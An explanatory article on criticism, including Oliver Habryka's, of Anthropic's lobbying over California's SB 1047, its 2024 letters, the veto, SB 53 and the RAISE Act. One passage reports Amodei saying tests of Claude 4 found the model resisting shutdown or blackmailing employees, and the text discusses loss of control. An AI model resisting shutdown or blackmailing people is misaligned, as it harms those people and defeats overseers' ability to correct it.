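# Oliver Habryka's criticism of Anthropic over California's SB 1047 and its AI policy lobbying

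## SB 1047 and Anthropic's two letters of 2024

SB 1047 was a 2024 California bill that would have put safety duties on the developers of the largest AI models. Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude models, asked for large changes to it that July. In August, after lawmakers had made some of those changes, the company wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom to express qualified support for the amended bill. Newsom vetoed the bill in September. Some members of the AI safety community, including Oliver Habryka, criticised how Anthropic had used its influence. The community is a loose network of researchers, funders and writers who think advanced AI could end in catastrophe. The dispute continued over SB 53, the AI transparency law California passed in 2025, and then over a leaked draft of a federal bill in 2026.

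Habryka runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind LessWrong, a forum where people who work on AI safety have long argued about the companies that build AI. He lists the AI Alignment Forum, the event venue Lighthaven and a grant programme, Lightspeed Grants, among Lightcone's other projects. He has also helped to choose grants at the Long-Term Future Fund, which funds AI safety work. His LessWrong account, habryka, has nearly 42,000 karma, the total of other users' votes on what he writes. When he criticised Anthropic, he was running the community's main meeting places, and its members had rated his writing highly for years.

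Much of the criticism judged Anthropic by one argument for why a company worried about AI should build it at all. The argument is that governments listen more to an industry's leading firms than to activists or small players, so a safety-minded company that trains leading models can press for better rules when politicians write them. Anyone who accepts this has a reason to tolerate the company's part in the AI race, and also a reason to watch its lobbying closely, since influence over policy is what justifies taking part. Anthropic's official case, in *Core views on AI safety* (2023), rests mainly on research instead. It holds that some dangers may appear only in systems near human level and that some safety methods work only on large models, so people who want to study either need access to frontier models. Policy influence has a smaller place in that case. If safety turned out to be unsolvable,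 the company saw its job as to "sound the alarm" so that the world's institutions could prevent the development of dangerous AI.

### How the bill worked

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024, and the Senate passed it 32 to 1. Early drafts covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations (single steps of arithmetic), and any other model that its developer could expect to perform as well as one trained at that scale in 2024. The 5 June version, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), dropped the performance test and covered a model only if its training used more than 10^26 operations and the computing power cost more than $100 million at market prices.

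The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) took up the bill on 18 June and proposed further amendments. A company that fine-tuned a covered model (trained it further) would take on a developer's duties if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations. The committee's staff noted that the kind of models the bill addressed were "not yet known to exist".

Before training such a model, a developer had to secure it against theft and misuse, build in a way to shut it down, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol, which was the centre of the bill, had to provide "reasonable assurance" that the model would not pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm, describe the tests behind that assurance in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, and state the conditions for a shutdown. The developer had to send the state a copy and review the protocol every year.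 After training, the developer had to assess the model and add safeguards, and could not release it if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. From 2028, an accredited outside auditor would have to certify compliance.

Critical harm meant mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also meant mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or from a model acting on its own in a way that would be a serious or violent felony if a human did it. The definition also covered other grave harms of comparable severity.

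The attorney general could sue a developer if there was reasonable cause to believe it had broken these rules. The strongest remedies, including damages and orders to delete a model or shut it down, required harm or an imminent threat to public safety. The committee's staff mentioned no such condition for the civil penalty, which was up to 10 percent of the cost of developing the model, excluding labour, for a first violation and up to 30 percent for later ones. A company could therefore face a large penalty for inadequate precautions before any harm had occurred. Anthropic called this pre-harm enforcement, and most of its objections related to it.

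A new office, the Frontier Model Division, would oversee the system under a five-member board. It would review the annual compliance certificates that a senior officer of each developer had to sign under penalty of perjury. It would also issue guidance, accredit auditors, charge fees and advise the attorney general on violations. From 2027 it could reset the compute threshold, but not the $100 million floor. Under the whistleblower rules, developers could not stop employees from taking evidence of non-compliance to the attorney general or punish them for doing so. Other provisions gave developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, made cloud companies check the identity of customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model, and required uniform public prices for access to models and computing clusters.

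### The letter of 23 July

Anthropic answered with a "support if amended" letter, a formal position in California lawmaking that promises support for a bill if legislators make stated changes. Hank Dempsey, the company's state and local policy lead, signed the letter and addressed it to Buffy Wicks, who chaired the Assembly Appropriations Committee. Anthropic (2024) wrote that it did not support the bill as it stood, but endorsed what it called the "safety core", the idea that frontier companies should have a safety plan, be honest with the public about it, and have an incentive to make it work. The company did not think private firms had adequate incentives to manage catastrophic risks by themselves. It had applied its own plan, the Responsible Scaling Policy, to two major product launches, and found the burden reasonable for any firm able to train a covered model.

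Anthropic's largest request was that the state sue before any harm occurred only if a company failed to write, publish or implement a protocol, if it made materially false statements about one, or if there was an imminent, catastrophic risk to public safety. The company would decide what the protocol contained. Anthropic argued that AI safety had no settled best practices for a state to enforce. Its leaders had spent months drafting the Responsible Scaling Policy, and the first product launch under it still uncovered many ambiguities. An agency that wrote detailed rules might be wrong about what prevents a catastrophe.

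Anthropic proposed deterrence in place of those rules. If a catastrophe occurred, a court would consider the quality of the developer's protocol when deciding whether the developer had taken reasonable care, and a defective protocol would make liability more likely. Anthropic compared this situation with that of a terrorist who uses a laptop to plan an attack. Courts rightly do not blame the laptop's maker, who cannot prevent such use. But an AI developer can train a model to refuse, so Anthropic thought developers have a duty to look for catastrophic uses and take reasonable measures against them.

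Anthropic thought the Frontier Model Division was no longer needed once enforcement was narrowed in this way, and asked lawmakers to abolish it. The company wrote that the division's mandate was broad and vague, that its staff would lack first-hand experience of building frontier models, and that its opinions or political agenda might harm start-ups and independent developers as well as large firms. It suggested that the existing Government Operations Agency could take over the one task of raising the threshold for covered models. Anthropic also wanted to delete the rule on uniform prices, which it considered unrelated to catastrophic risk and liable to disturb the market, and the identity checks on cloud customers, which it said duplicated federal requirements. It wanted to limit whistleblower protection to reports of false statements about a protocol or failures to follow it, because it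 thought the broader wording could encourage leaks of intellectual property on matters with little bearing on catastrophe.

Anthropic described the rest of its requests as minor. Several dealt with testing and paperwork:

- The bill should expect less precise and reproducible test plans. Protocols were "wet clay", training runs could last months, and early detail might lock the industry into poor practice.
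- Lawmakers should fix wording that seemed to forbid outside testing of a model until someone had tested it.
- Developers should publish a redacted protocol and keep a copy for five years, since there would be no division to file it with.
- The deadline for reporting incidents should move from 72 hours to 15 days, because the shorter one would distract the people handling the incident.

The others concerned liability and scope:

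- References to perjury and criminal penalties should go, as inessential to the bill's aims.
- The definition of critical harm should exclude military and intelligence operations in line with US national security objectives, a subject Anthropic thought fitter for federal debate, and should lose its vague last clause.
- Whistleblower duties should not extend to contractors and subcontractors, a class that might run from data labellers to food vendors.
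- Fine-tuning should create a new covered model only above $10 million or 10 percent of the original model's cost, whichever was greater. That would be more predictable and would spare smaller firms.
- Courts should order "full securing", meaning the deletion of all but a few closely guarded copies of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). Complete deletion could destroy an asset that had taken enormous time and money to create.

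Dempsey closed by saying that Anthropic would support the bill if lawmakers made every change, and "may or may not" do so if they made only some.

### The August amendments

Lawmakers made some of the changes Anthropic requested. In a 15 August statement quoted in TechRepublic's *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic*, Wiener said that the amendments did not reflect "100%" of Anthropic's requests but that he had accepted "a number of very reasonable" ones. *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, by Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which co-sponsored the bill, goes through the amendments point by point. It mostly matches the final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), which both houses passed two weeks later. The table compares the June version with Anthropic's requests and the final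 text.

| Original bill (June) | Anthropic's request (July) | Amended bill (August) |
|---|---|---|
| Civil penalties possible without any harm | Suits before harm only over a missing protocol, false statements or imminent catastrophic risk | Civil penalties against developers for safety violations only after harm or on an imminent threat; injunctions still available earlier |
| "Reasonable assurance" against critical harm | Quality of the protocol to count in judging "reasonable care" | "Reasonable care", with the protocol's quality as one factor |
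| Frontier Model Division under a board of five | Abolish the division | Division abolished; main duties pass to the Government Operations Agency; board grows to nine |
| Certificates under penalty of perjury | Remove perjury and criminal penalties | Statements of compliance; no new criminal liability |
| Fine-tuning threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations | $10 million or 10 percent of original cost, whichever is greater | 3 × 10^25 operations and more than $10 million |
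| Uniform public prices | Delete | Deleted |
| Identity checks on cloud customers | Delete | Kept |
| Incident reports within 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Whistleblower protection for reports of any non-compliance | Limit to false statements and breaches of the protocol; leave out contractors | Broad protection kept; contractors' staff may use the developer's internal process |

The change to enforcement drew the most attention. Silicon Republic's *California amends AI safety bill after Anthropic suggestions* reported that the attorney general could no longer sue over negligent safety practices before a catastrophe. That slightly overstates the change, since the bill kept penalties for an imminent threat and the power to seek an injunction. It no longer explicitly named deletion and full shutdown as remedies, but it kept the catch-all clause on critical harm. The final bill was stricter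 on audits than the June text. Developers would need an independent audit every year from 2026, under binding state rules for auditors.

### The letter of 21 August

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed the second letter and sent it to Governor Newsom. In it, Anthropic (2024) described the amended bill as "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill". The company now believed that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", but was "not certain of this". Amodei did not ask Newsom to sign the bill, and people later disputed whether the letter counted as support.

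Anthropic saw three benefits in the bill. It would require companies to adopt safety protocols and be honest about them, at a time when some had none and nothing stopped the others from misleading the public about theirs. Tying liability to the quality of a company's protocol would discourage carelessness about how customers might misuse its models. The bill would also give developers a reason to invest in the science of reducing risk as well as in more capable models. Amodei thought that serious misuse might be possible in as little as one to three years, and that companies like his could manage the compliance burden. He wrote that regulating national security risks might in theory belong to the federal government, but he was concerned that Congress would not act in time.

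His doubts began with the Government Operations Agency. Its guidance on protocols would not bind developers, but its rules for auditors would, and auditors would have to judge compliance with every part of the bill, including the language on reasonable care. As best Anthropic understood, this would not bring back unnecessary pre-harm enforcement, but the wording could allow it. The attorney general's power to seek an injunction before any harm was "still a vector for overreach". The bill also kept the cloud checks, the short deadline for incident reports and the whistleblower rules, despite the company's objections. Anthropic expected these burdens to be manageable if the executive branch applied the law judiciously.

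The letter ended by recommending that any future law require transparency about safety practices, add incentives that make those practices effective, and keep collateral damage low. It added that prescriptive rules might make sense once best practices had settled, perhaps in two to three years. Amodei partly blamed the opposition to SB 1047 on its proponents, who he said had "underrated" the problem of collateral damage until very late.

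### Other companies and the veto

OpenAI opposed the bill, arguing that such rules should come from the federal government rather than a state (Ghaffary, 2024). Rob Sherman, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, told lawmakers in a letter quoted by the European Audiovisual Observatory that the bill would "make the AI ecosystem less safe" and endanger the open-source models on which start-ups rely. Elon Musk, who owned the rival developer xAI, supported the bill. LAist also listed the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, whistleblowers who had worked at OpenAI, and Anthropic as supporters. The bill passed the Assembly by 48 votes to 16 on 28 August and the Senate by 30 to 9 the next day, according to Tech Policy Press.

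Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. He objected mainly to its threshold, which neither of Anthropic's letters had opposed. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) argued that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also faulted the bill for applying strict standards to a large system's most basic functions while ignoring whether any system was used in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data. He wrote that any regulatory framework had to rest on an empirical analysis of where AI systems and their capabilities were heading. He accepted that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did nothing, and said the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

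## Habryka's objections to the letters and the replies

Habryka has published little about SB 1047 under his own name. There is no well-attested statement by him on the July or August letter, or on the bill after its veto. Other people made the detailed case against Anthropic's lobbying, mostly on LessWrong, which Habryka runs, and on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists (people who try to work out how to do the most good).

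Habryka's best-documented criticism of Anthropic that summer was about how it treated its staff. In July 2024 he disclosed that the company had asked employees to sign agreements never to disparage it and never to reveal that they had signed. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, answered that the company was removing such terms and regretted that some agreements had been "unclear" about whether people could mention them. Habryka replied that this was, as far as he could tell, "a straightforward lie", because the agreements he had seen plainly forbade mentioning them. Neel Nanda, a researcher who had signed one, confirmed that his was explicit. Habryka was accusing Anthropic of misdescribing its own conduct, whereas most people who objected to the SB 1047 letters thought the company wanted the wrong law.

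### Enforcement before harm

A long LessWrong analysis by someone other than Habryka examined each request in the July letter. Its author was most concerned about the request to limit lawsuits before any harm had occurred. The June bill would have let the attorney general sue a company over a grossly inadequate testing plan. The analyst considered this power the bill's main means of preventing a catastrophe, and pointed out that some harms are hard to remedy afterwards. But the state might also use it to impose unjustified costs. The analyst thought it "extremely unclear" how often the power would do any good, since that might depend heavily on who worked at the Frontier Model Division.

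Anthropic wanted courts to judge the quality of a developer's protocol after a catastrophe. The analyst doubted that courts would do better than the division. Industry was less likely to capture courts, but judges would almost certainly have no expertise in AI. Anthropic's request for less precise test plans did not persuade the analyst either, because a company that cannot write down a repeatable procedure probably cannot carry it out reliably. The analyst also found it odd that a company should be free to stop employees from telling the attorney general about a model they reasonably believed to be dangerous. The analyst considered leaks a fair concern but thought it would be better to limit the damage from mistaken reports.

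Even so, the analyst agreed with Anthropic that the rule on uniform prices should be deleted, and remained unsure whether the June bill was good overall. With all of Anthropic's changes, the bill would have had much less effect, good or bad. The analyst would "probably take the gamble" on the new division.

A commenter on the analysis explained that liability might deter too little because a company cannot lose more than it has. In the commenter's example, a developer worth $5 billion could pay for $1 billion of damage caused by its model, so it would have good reason to prevent that damage. If the model caused $400 billion of damage, the developer would lose its $5 billion and other people would bear the remaining $395 billion.

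If the larger disaster has a 1 percent chance of happening, the expected damage is $4 billion, but the developer's expected loss is only $50 million. A $100 million precaution that removed the danger entirely would prevent forty times its cost in expected damage, but the developer would still save money by skipping it.

The commenter proposed penalising the risk itself, as the law does when a nuclear plant follows unsafe practices that never cause an accident. Liability might still work if several billion-dollar accidents happened months or years before a much larger one, since developers would learn caution by paying for them. It would fail if AI went quickly from causing no catastrophes to causing one that no developer could pay for. Another user preferred compulsory insurance for a very large sum, which would depend on insurers pricing safety practices accurately and on some catastrophes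 being small enough for insurers to survive.

In its August letter, Anthropic accepted part of this, acknowledging that transparency rules alone could let companies "declare very weak safety and security practices" and face only public disapproval. It named stronger liability, insurance regulation and private regulators as possible ways to add tougher incentives. Stronger liability does little to deter a company that would go bankrupt anyway. Insurance regulation and private regulators might help, but Anthropic did not ask lawmakers to add either to SB 1047.

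The fines in the June bill would not have closed the gap by themselves. For a model that cost $100 million to develop, the penalty for a first violation could not exceed $10 million. But the state could have sought that penalty before a disaster happened, and the attorney general could also have asked a court to order the developer to comply. The August amendments kept the power to seek such an order, so the final bill included part of what the critics wanted.

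Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, told Vox that Anthropic's proposal was "like banning the FDA from requiring clinical trials". Another critic noted that reckless driving is illegal even when nobody gets hurt. Both comparisons assume that the authorities can recognise carelessness. Anthropic replied that nobody yet knew enough about AI safety to write the rules. Amodei accepted in the August letter that detailed rules often work in mature industries such as aerospace and car-making. A year later he told KQED, a San Francisco public broadcaster, that he had "mixed feelings" about SB 1047, because complying with "all these precise tests" would have been too rigid and the tests would soon have been out of date. That overstates how much the bill prescribed, since developers would have designed their own tests, though they would have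 had to meet the bill's general standards and consider state guidance.

Critics had several answers to the argument from immature science:

- If dangerous systems were two or three years away, and a new agency needed two or three years to become useful, the state had to start before best practice had settled.
- Britain's AI Security Institute had shown that a government body could hire people with experience of frontier models.
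- One commenter guessed that the division would be worth creating even with only a 20 to 40 percent chance of giving good guidance, because companies could still take any further precautions they liked.

The commenter's guess depends on the remaining guidance being useless but harmless. Anthropic feared that bad guidance would tie the industry to poor practices and divert effort from better ones.

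Anthropic's July letter accepted lawsuits against any developer that failed to write, publish or implement a safety protocol. Some critics therefore overstated their case when they later wrote that Anthropic had opposed every form of enforcement before harm, and even the requirement to have a protocol. The Nation (2024) reported that Wiener welcomed the "bulk" of Anthropic's proposals but was reluctant to give up enforcement before harm. An anonymous researcher at a top AI company told the magazine that safety colleagues seemed "broadly supportive" of the bill and "annoyed with the Anthropic letter". This is one person's impression, but it suggests that some of the irritation came from inside the industry.

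### Misuse and loss of control

In the August letter, Amodei warned of misuse in cyberattacks and biology. He did not mention the risk that a model might escape its developer's control, although the bill covered serious harm from a model acting on its own.

LessWrong users disagreed about how much this mattered. One welcomed the letter as a clear statement of Anthropic's views on AI risk. Another objected that it "just talks about catastrophic misuse risk" and hoped this did not reflect the company's real priorities, but still called the letter "overall good". The first user conceded that Amodei had left out important parts of Anthropic's worldview, but maintained that the letter was much better than OpenAI's and than some of Anthropic's earlier statements.

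The omission matters to the dispute about enforcement because liability works fairly well for misuse but much less well for loss of control. In a misuse case, a customer does harm with a product the developer has released, and a court can then ask what the developer did to prevent it. With loss of control, a model might cause a disaster before release, and the disaster might be too large for any court to remedy. In July, the LessWrong analyst had made the related point that broad whistleblower protection, repeatable tests and lawsuits over weak protocols make more sense if the goal is to prevent a disaster from which there is no recovery. Anthropic had asked lawmakers to cut back all of these. The analyst added that SB 1047 itself seemed muddled about whether its purpose was to prevent such a disaster.

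Another user could not see how Anthropic could expect catastrophic risks within one to three years yet oppose both early enforcement and a state office that would help the government understand the technology. Someone tentatively offered two explanations. Anthropic might expect to have dangerous capabilities soon but be confident that it can contain them, and think smaller companies are still far behind. Or it might expect those companies to catch up so fast that only the FBI, the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies could respond, which would leave little for a state office to do. The second explanation fits poorly with the August letter, in which Amodei wrote that Congress would probably not act in time.

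Amodei may simply have chosen the dangers a governor would most easily understand. By September 2025 he was mentioning the other kind in public. Explaining his support for SB 53 to KQED, he said that tests of Claude 4 had found the model "resisting being shut down or blackmailing employees".

### Influence over policy

On the EA Forum, one user wrote that the July letter seemed to undermine Anthropic's whole reason for existing, which the user understood to be the seat-at-the-table argument for building leading AI to gain influence over policy. The user had heard nobody in the AI safety community defend the letter and asked for the best possible defence. Another user replied that the letter was no new betrayal, because Anthropic's leaders had already opposed strong regulation in public. If so, the company was consistent, but the seat-at-the-table argument is weaker, because supporters had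 little reason to expect Anthropic to use its influence in favour of strong regulation.

One commenter recalled believing in 2022 and early 2023 that companies which acknowledged AI risk would support sensible rules, and that this was part of the case for supporting Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The commenter wrote that those predictions "have not aged well", but that the dispute had at least taught people in AI policy where the industry stood. The outcome also mattered outside California because, as the Carnegie Endowment (2024) noted in an analysis of the bill's defeat, most of the world's leading AI companies are based in the state, and its laws on matters such as carbon emissions and digital privacy have long influenced national policy.

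Critics also worried that Anthropic's reputation for caution would help the bill's opponents. *What is up with Anthropic’s public communications?*, a LessWrong post, criticized the company's warnings about overregulation for making necessary measures harder to propose, and noted that Anthropic had recently joined TechNet, a trade group that opposed SB 1047. TechNet was working against a bill that Anthropic said it would support if lawmakers amended it, though a company can belong to a trade group without sharing all its positions. The August letter worked against the bill's opponents. One of Anthropic's harshest critics later conceded that the company and xAI, by accepting the bill, had somewhat undermined the opponents who predicted disaster for the industry.

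Tegmark made a more serious accusation, telling Vox that Anthropic had proposed amendments touching the remit of every committee in the legislature, which would give each committee another chance to kill the bill. He called this "a cynical procedural move" and "straight out of Big Tech's playbook". Anthropic's spokesperson replied that the bill as written might weaken the country's lead in AI, and that the company wanted it to focus on frontier model safety. A commenter who helped keep LessWrong's servers running wrote that Tegmark's claim was worth investigating and "would be pretty bad" if true. Anthropic's requests did not trap the bill in a series of committees. It left the Assembly Appropriations Committee in mid-August and passed both houses by the end of the month. This timetable gives Tegmark's accusation little support, though it does not show what Anthropic intended.

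Several commenters also thought that Anthropic's commercial interests had probably influenced its position. One pointed out that those interests might have favoured the bill, since Anthropic was perhaps the company best prepared to comply and its competitors might have struggled. A later critic alleged that Anthropic had opposed identity checks on cloud customers because of Amazon, its investor and a large cloud provider, but offered no document or named witness. Anthropic said it opposed the checks because they duplicated federal requirements. The LessWrong analyst thought this reason was good enough if true, unless the federal requirements depended on an executive order that the next president could repeal.

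### Whether the August letter counted as support

The subject line of Anthropic's August letter to the governor was only "RE: SB 1047 (Wiener)", and some critics concluded from this that the company had never supported the bill. Guides to lobbying in California advise people who write to the governor about a bill to put "Support", "Oppose" or a request for signature in the subject line, on the assumption that the governor's staff sort letters by it. The critics added that Anthropic knew the convention, because it had stated its "support if amended" position in the subject line of its July letter.

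Other people at the time read the letter as support. Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024) reported that Anthropic had announced its support with some reservations. *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*, an Astral Codex Ten blog post giving the supporters' account of the campaign, says Anthropic "dithered" over an earlier version but "ultimately came out in support". The supporters' reading is some evidence that the letter was supportive, since they had little reason to flatter a company that had asked for so many changes.

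The critics are right about the form of the letter and have a point about its content. Amodei went beyond neutrality in judging that the bill's benefits "likely" outweighed its costs, but he did not ask Newsom to do anything. Anthropic (2025) was much plainer a year later, when it announced that it was "endorsing" SB 53. A clearer letter might not have changed the outcome in 2024. In his veto message, Newsom objected to the bill's design and did not mention a lack of support from AI companies.

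### Amodei's account of the strategy

Amodei explained Anthropic's approach to SB 1047 in a December 2026 post replying to Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), not Habryka. He said the original bill could not become law unless a large AI company became at least neutral towards it, so Anthropic sought a compromise. He also called the governor. On this view, the July letter helped the bill by setting out terms on which a leading developer would stop objecting.

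However, Anthropic was itself a large AI company, and could have met the condition in July by declaring itself neutral on the bill as it stood. The need for a compromise therefore came partly from Anthropic's own objections. It had good reason to ask for changes before shifting its position if it was right that early enforcement would have locked in bad rules, but if it was wrong, it was helping to create the obstacle that it then offered to remove.

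A defender of the company had made a similar argument on LessWrong in late 2025. A critic had accused Anthropic of lobbying hard to weaken the bill, trying to kill it, and behaving better than other AI companies only because of pressure from its own staff. The defender called the first charge "complicated" and the other two false, and said Anthropic had tried to replace a strong bill that could not succeed with a weaker one that could. The August letter is some evidence against the charge that Anthropic wanted to kill the bill, since a company with that aim could have stayed opposed. The claim about staff pressure rested on unnamed sources, and outsiders cannot check it.

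Another user doubted the whole defence. They thought strong support from one of about three leading companies would surely have improved the bill's chances, and suggested that Anthropic could still have said the bill was best as it was. They also asked how Anthropic's leaders could have been so confident that the original would fail. The defender answered only that politics at this level takes expertise and a lot of specific context, which may be true but gives outsiders nothing to assess.

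Newsom vetoed even the weakened bill, although both Anthropic and Musk favoured it. It is hard to believe that he would have signed the stronger version in the same circumstances, so the veto partly supports Amodei's view that the original was in trouble. The trouble was more with the governor than with the legislature, since the Senate had passed an earlier version almost unanimously.

But the compromise did not produce a law either. It did not address Newsom's main objection, which was to the threshold for covered models. If he meant what he wrote, Anthropic's compromise dealt with the wrong problem, and the bill gave up much of its early enforcement for nothing. Critics still cannot show that an unqualified endorsement from Anthropic in July would have saved the bill. Musk's support did not save it, and Newsom never had to decide on the original bill with Anthropic fully supporting it.

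## The wider dispute over Anthropic's lobbying, 2024–2025

After SB 1047, critics in the AI safety community examined Anthropic's lobbying on other laws in Washington, New York and Brussels. Some concluded that the company resisted strong regulation wherever it was proposed, and that its conduct over the California bill had been typical.

There is no well-attested statement by Habryka from 2024 or 2025 about Anthropic's lobbying on laws other than SB 1047. The closest are undated comments that appeared on the profile page of his LessWrong account, habryka, in November 2026, and he may have written them after 2025.

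In one of them he discussed whether a careful person could join the AI race and stop at the brink of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). He objected that the careful person would not be the one deciding. The best anyone might get, he wrote, was "Anthropic executives bound by a giant pile of commitments" that made them very hesitant to stop, because most of their backers would benefit only if the company kept racing. He also asked how the organisation would know when it had reached the brink. This objection concerns investors more than lobbying, but it matters to anyone considering a job at Anthropic because they trust its leaders.

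Without naming Anthropic, Habryka also doubted the case for restricting sales of AI chips to China, a policy the company has supported partly by arguing that the United States must stay ahead. He wrote that controls justified in this way were part of a racing strategy and had hurt diplomacy. He thought they might also push other countries to build their own chip supply chains, which would weaken the current bottleneck in chip manufacturing, one of the best means governments have of slowing AI down. He accepted that a lead in AI might help Washington negotiate a treaty, but thought the argument weak because most American leverage comes from elsewhere. If he is right, a policy Anthropic has asked for makes an international slowdown harder to reach.

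### What policymakers heard

At the Hill & Valley Forum in Washington in May 2024, Senator Cory Booker asked Jack Clark, Anthropic's co-founder and head of policy, an open question about his priorities. Clark wanted the government to put AI to good use and said the greatest risk was America "not using it". He favoured tests to stop companies releasing products that could help a hostile state or group, but thought existing law could mostly deal with the rest.

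A LessWrong commenter concluded that Clark either cared little about misalignment (AI systems pursuing goals their makers did not intend) or had not been candid with policymakers. Another possible explanation is that Clark chose the subject he thought a senator could do the most about. After the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, covered criticisms of Anthropic in its newsletter, a reader replied that Clark had doubted some policies but supported others.

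Anthropic's membership of TechNet, the trade group that opposed SB 1047, is undisputed, but it is weak evidence of what the company itself wanted. TechNet later backed federal preemption, in which a federal law overrides state AI laws, while Anthropic opposed it, so the group has lobbied against the company's stated position. That disagreement is the closest thing to a reply to criticism of the membership, but it does not explain why a company that wanted regulation would belong to a group working against it.

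The claim that Anthropic was more hostile to regulation in private than in public is less well supported. One critic had heard this from a few people in Washington and the EU, but they declined when asked to say on the record who had said what at which meeting. Another critic withheld the details of a meeting because they would identify an informant. A press report drew on several people familiar with meetings in Congress, but it did not distinguish Anthropic from OpenAI and similar companies. These accounts may be true, but they may also come from the same few people. The alleged gap is also not very large, since Clark and Amodei were already arguing against strong regulation in public.

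### The charges of November 2025

On 28 November 2025, one of Anthropic's harshest critics published a long post on LessWrong and the EA Forum arguing that the company's leaders did not deserve trust. The author accused them of breaking promises not to advance AI capabilities, quietly weakening the company's safety policy, and lobbying against the rules they claimed to want. The post quoted Habryka on Anthropic's non-disparagement agreements, but it was not a statement of his views, and its author had recently made public accusations against him too.

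The best-documented charge about lobbying was that Amodei had changed what he asked for. In July 2023 he told the Senate that the law should require tests and audits at regular points during training, and should make models meet certain standards before release. In a 2025 opinion piece opposing a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws, he asked for much less, saying that such laws should be "narrowly focused on transparency". The critic who made the charge went further and inferred that Amodei now opposed even laws that would make companies keep to their own safety policies, but by then Anthropic had endorsed SB 53, which is such a law.

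The author reported that European policymakers and people at nonprofits, all anonymous, had heard Anthropic's representatives oppose government-required safety policies, using the same talking points as OpenAI's representatives. The author also wrote that in May 2025 someone had warned members of Anthropic's board, and of the trust that appoints some of its directors, about a plan to join other companies in weakening or killing the EU's code of practice for advanced AI. Such a warning would not establish that the plan existed. Anthropic later signed the code.

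An Anthropic employee had answered an earlier version of the first claim. The employee distinguished laws that require a company to have a safety policy from laws that dictate the policy's contents, and suspected that Anthropic's representatives had opposed only the second kind. The employee thought it would have been a serious mistake to write the ideas of 2023 into law. A critic asked when it would stop being too soon to write such ideas into law, given that Amodei expected much more dangerous systems between 2025 and 2028. The employee replied that it depended on the content of each proposal. The distinction between the two kinds of law is reasonable, but without a record of the meetings, nobody who wasn't there can tell which kind Anthropic's representatives were opposing.

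New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in 2025. The bill would have put safety duties on developers that spent more than $100 million on computing power to train frontier models. Clark publicly criticised it, saying that some definitions were too broad, that the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents was too short, and that companies might get no chance to fix a faulty safety plan before the state took action. He added that the state could apparently impose multi-million-dollar fines for minor technical violations, which he called "a real risk to smaller companies".

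Alex Bores, the state assembly member who wrote the bill, called parts of this "misleading and/or inflammatory". He replied that:

- the bill covered only a very small group of companies with very large resources;
- courts typically kept maximum fines for severe violations;
- financial firms already had 72 hours to report cyber incidents, and the first report could be short;
- a right to correct violations before enforcement would leave the law toothless.

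Bores was right about small companies. Clark had hedged his remark about the fines with "it appears", but the spending threshold made clear who would pay them. Clark's complaints about definitions and deadlines were ordinary disagreements about drafting. The November post called the remark a lie and said that Clark "would have known" it was false. A commenter objected that the evidence did not establish that inference. Clark's words show that he misdescribed the bill in a way that helped its opponents, who were presenting it as a burden on start-ups.

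The author also alleged, again citing an anonymous source, that in December 2024 Clark had pressed Jay Obernolte, a California congressman, for federal preemption of state AI laws. The allegation is compatible with Anthropic's public opposition to the ten-year ban, because a company can want one national standard and still object to removing state laws without replacing them. Clark wrote during the RAISE dispute that there would ideally be "a single rule for the country".

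Reactions to the post were mixed even among people who thought Anthropic had behaved badly. One commenter, who disclosed owning OpenAI shares and being friends with Habryka, agreed that somebody should collect the evidence in one place. But the commenter advised readers to treat the post as a set of links and mostly ignore the story around them, and argued that "untrustworthy" meant little without a standard of comparison, such as other AI companies or companies in general. The author replied that a conclusion can be simple and still true, and asked critics to point to specific errors.

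### Whether to work there

The November post urged people to reconsider taking jobs at Anthropic outside safety research, and asked existing staff either to press for better governance or to stop making the company's models more capable. In an earlier LessWrong discussion, one commenter had described how a worried employee might justify staying. In the commenter's example, the employee puts the chance of catastrophe at 15 percent if Anthropic is first to build artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people) and at 30 percent if another company is. If Anthropic has a one-in-five chance of being first, its taking part lowers the overall risk from 30 to 27 percent.

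A faster race could easily cancel those three points. Another critic objected that rivals would still build their own systems after Anthropic had built one. The commenter's case also relied on other benefits of having Anthropic at the frontier, including its political advocacy. If Anthropic's lobbying gets better laws passed, it strengthens the case for working there beyond those numbers, but if it weakens laws, it is a further reason against working there.

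Some people rejected the calculation. One argued that it is wrong to race to build something that could kill everyone just because others are doing so, as it is wrong to murder someone whom others already plan to murder. On that view, better lobbying would not make the work acceptable. A defender replied that refusing to murder someone normally leaves them alive, whereas refusing to build AI might only mean that someone else builds it.

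### What SB 53 added

Anthropic's strongest answer to the charge that it opposed all regulation came on 8 September 2025, when it endorsed SB 53, Scott Wiener's second attempt at a California law on frontier AI. As Anthropic described it, the bill would require large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Before releasing a powerful new model, they would have to report the risks they had found and the steps they had taken. They would have to tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days and give it confidential summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from models used only inside the company. The bill would also protect whistleblowers and fine developers that broke their own published commitments.

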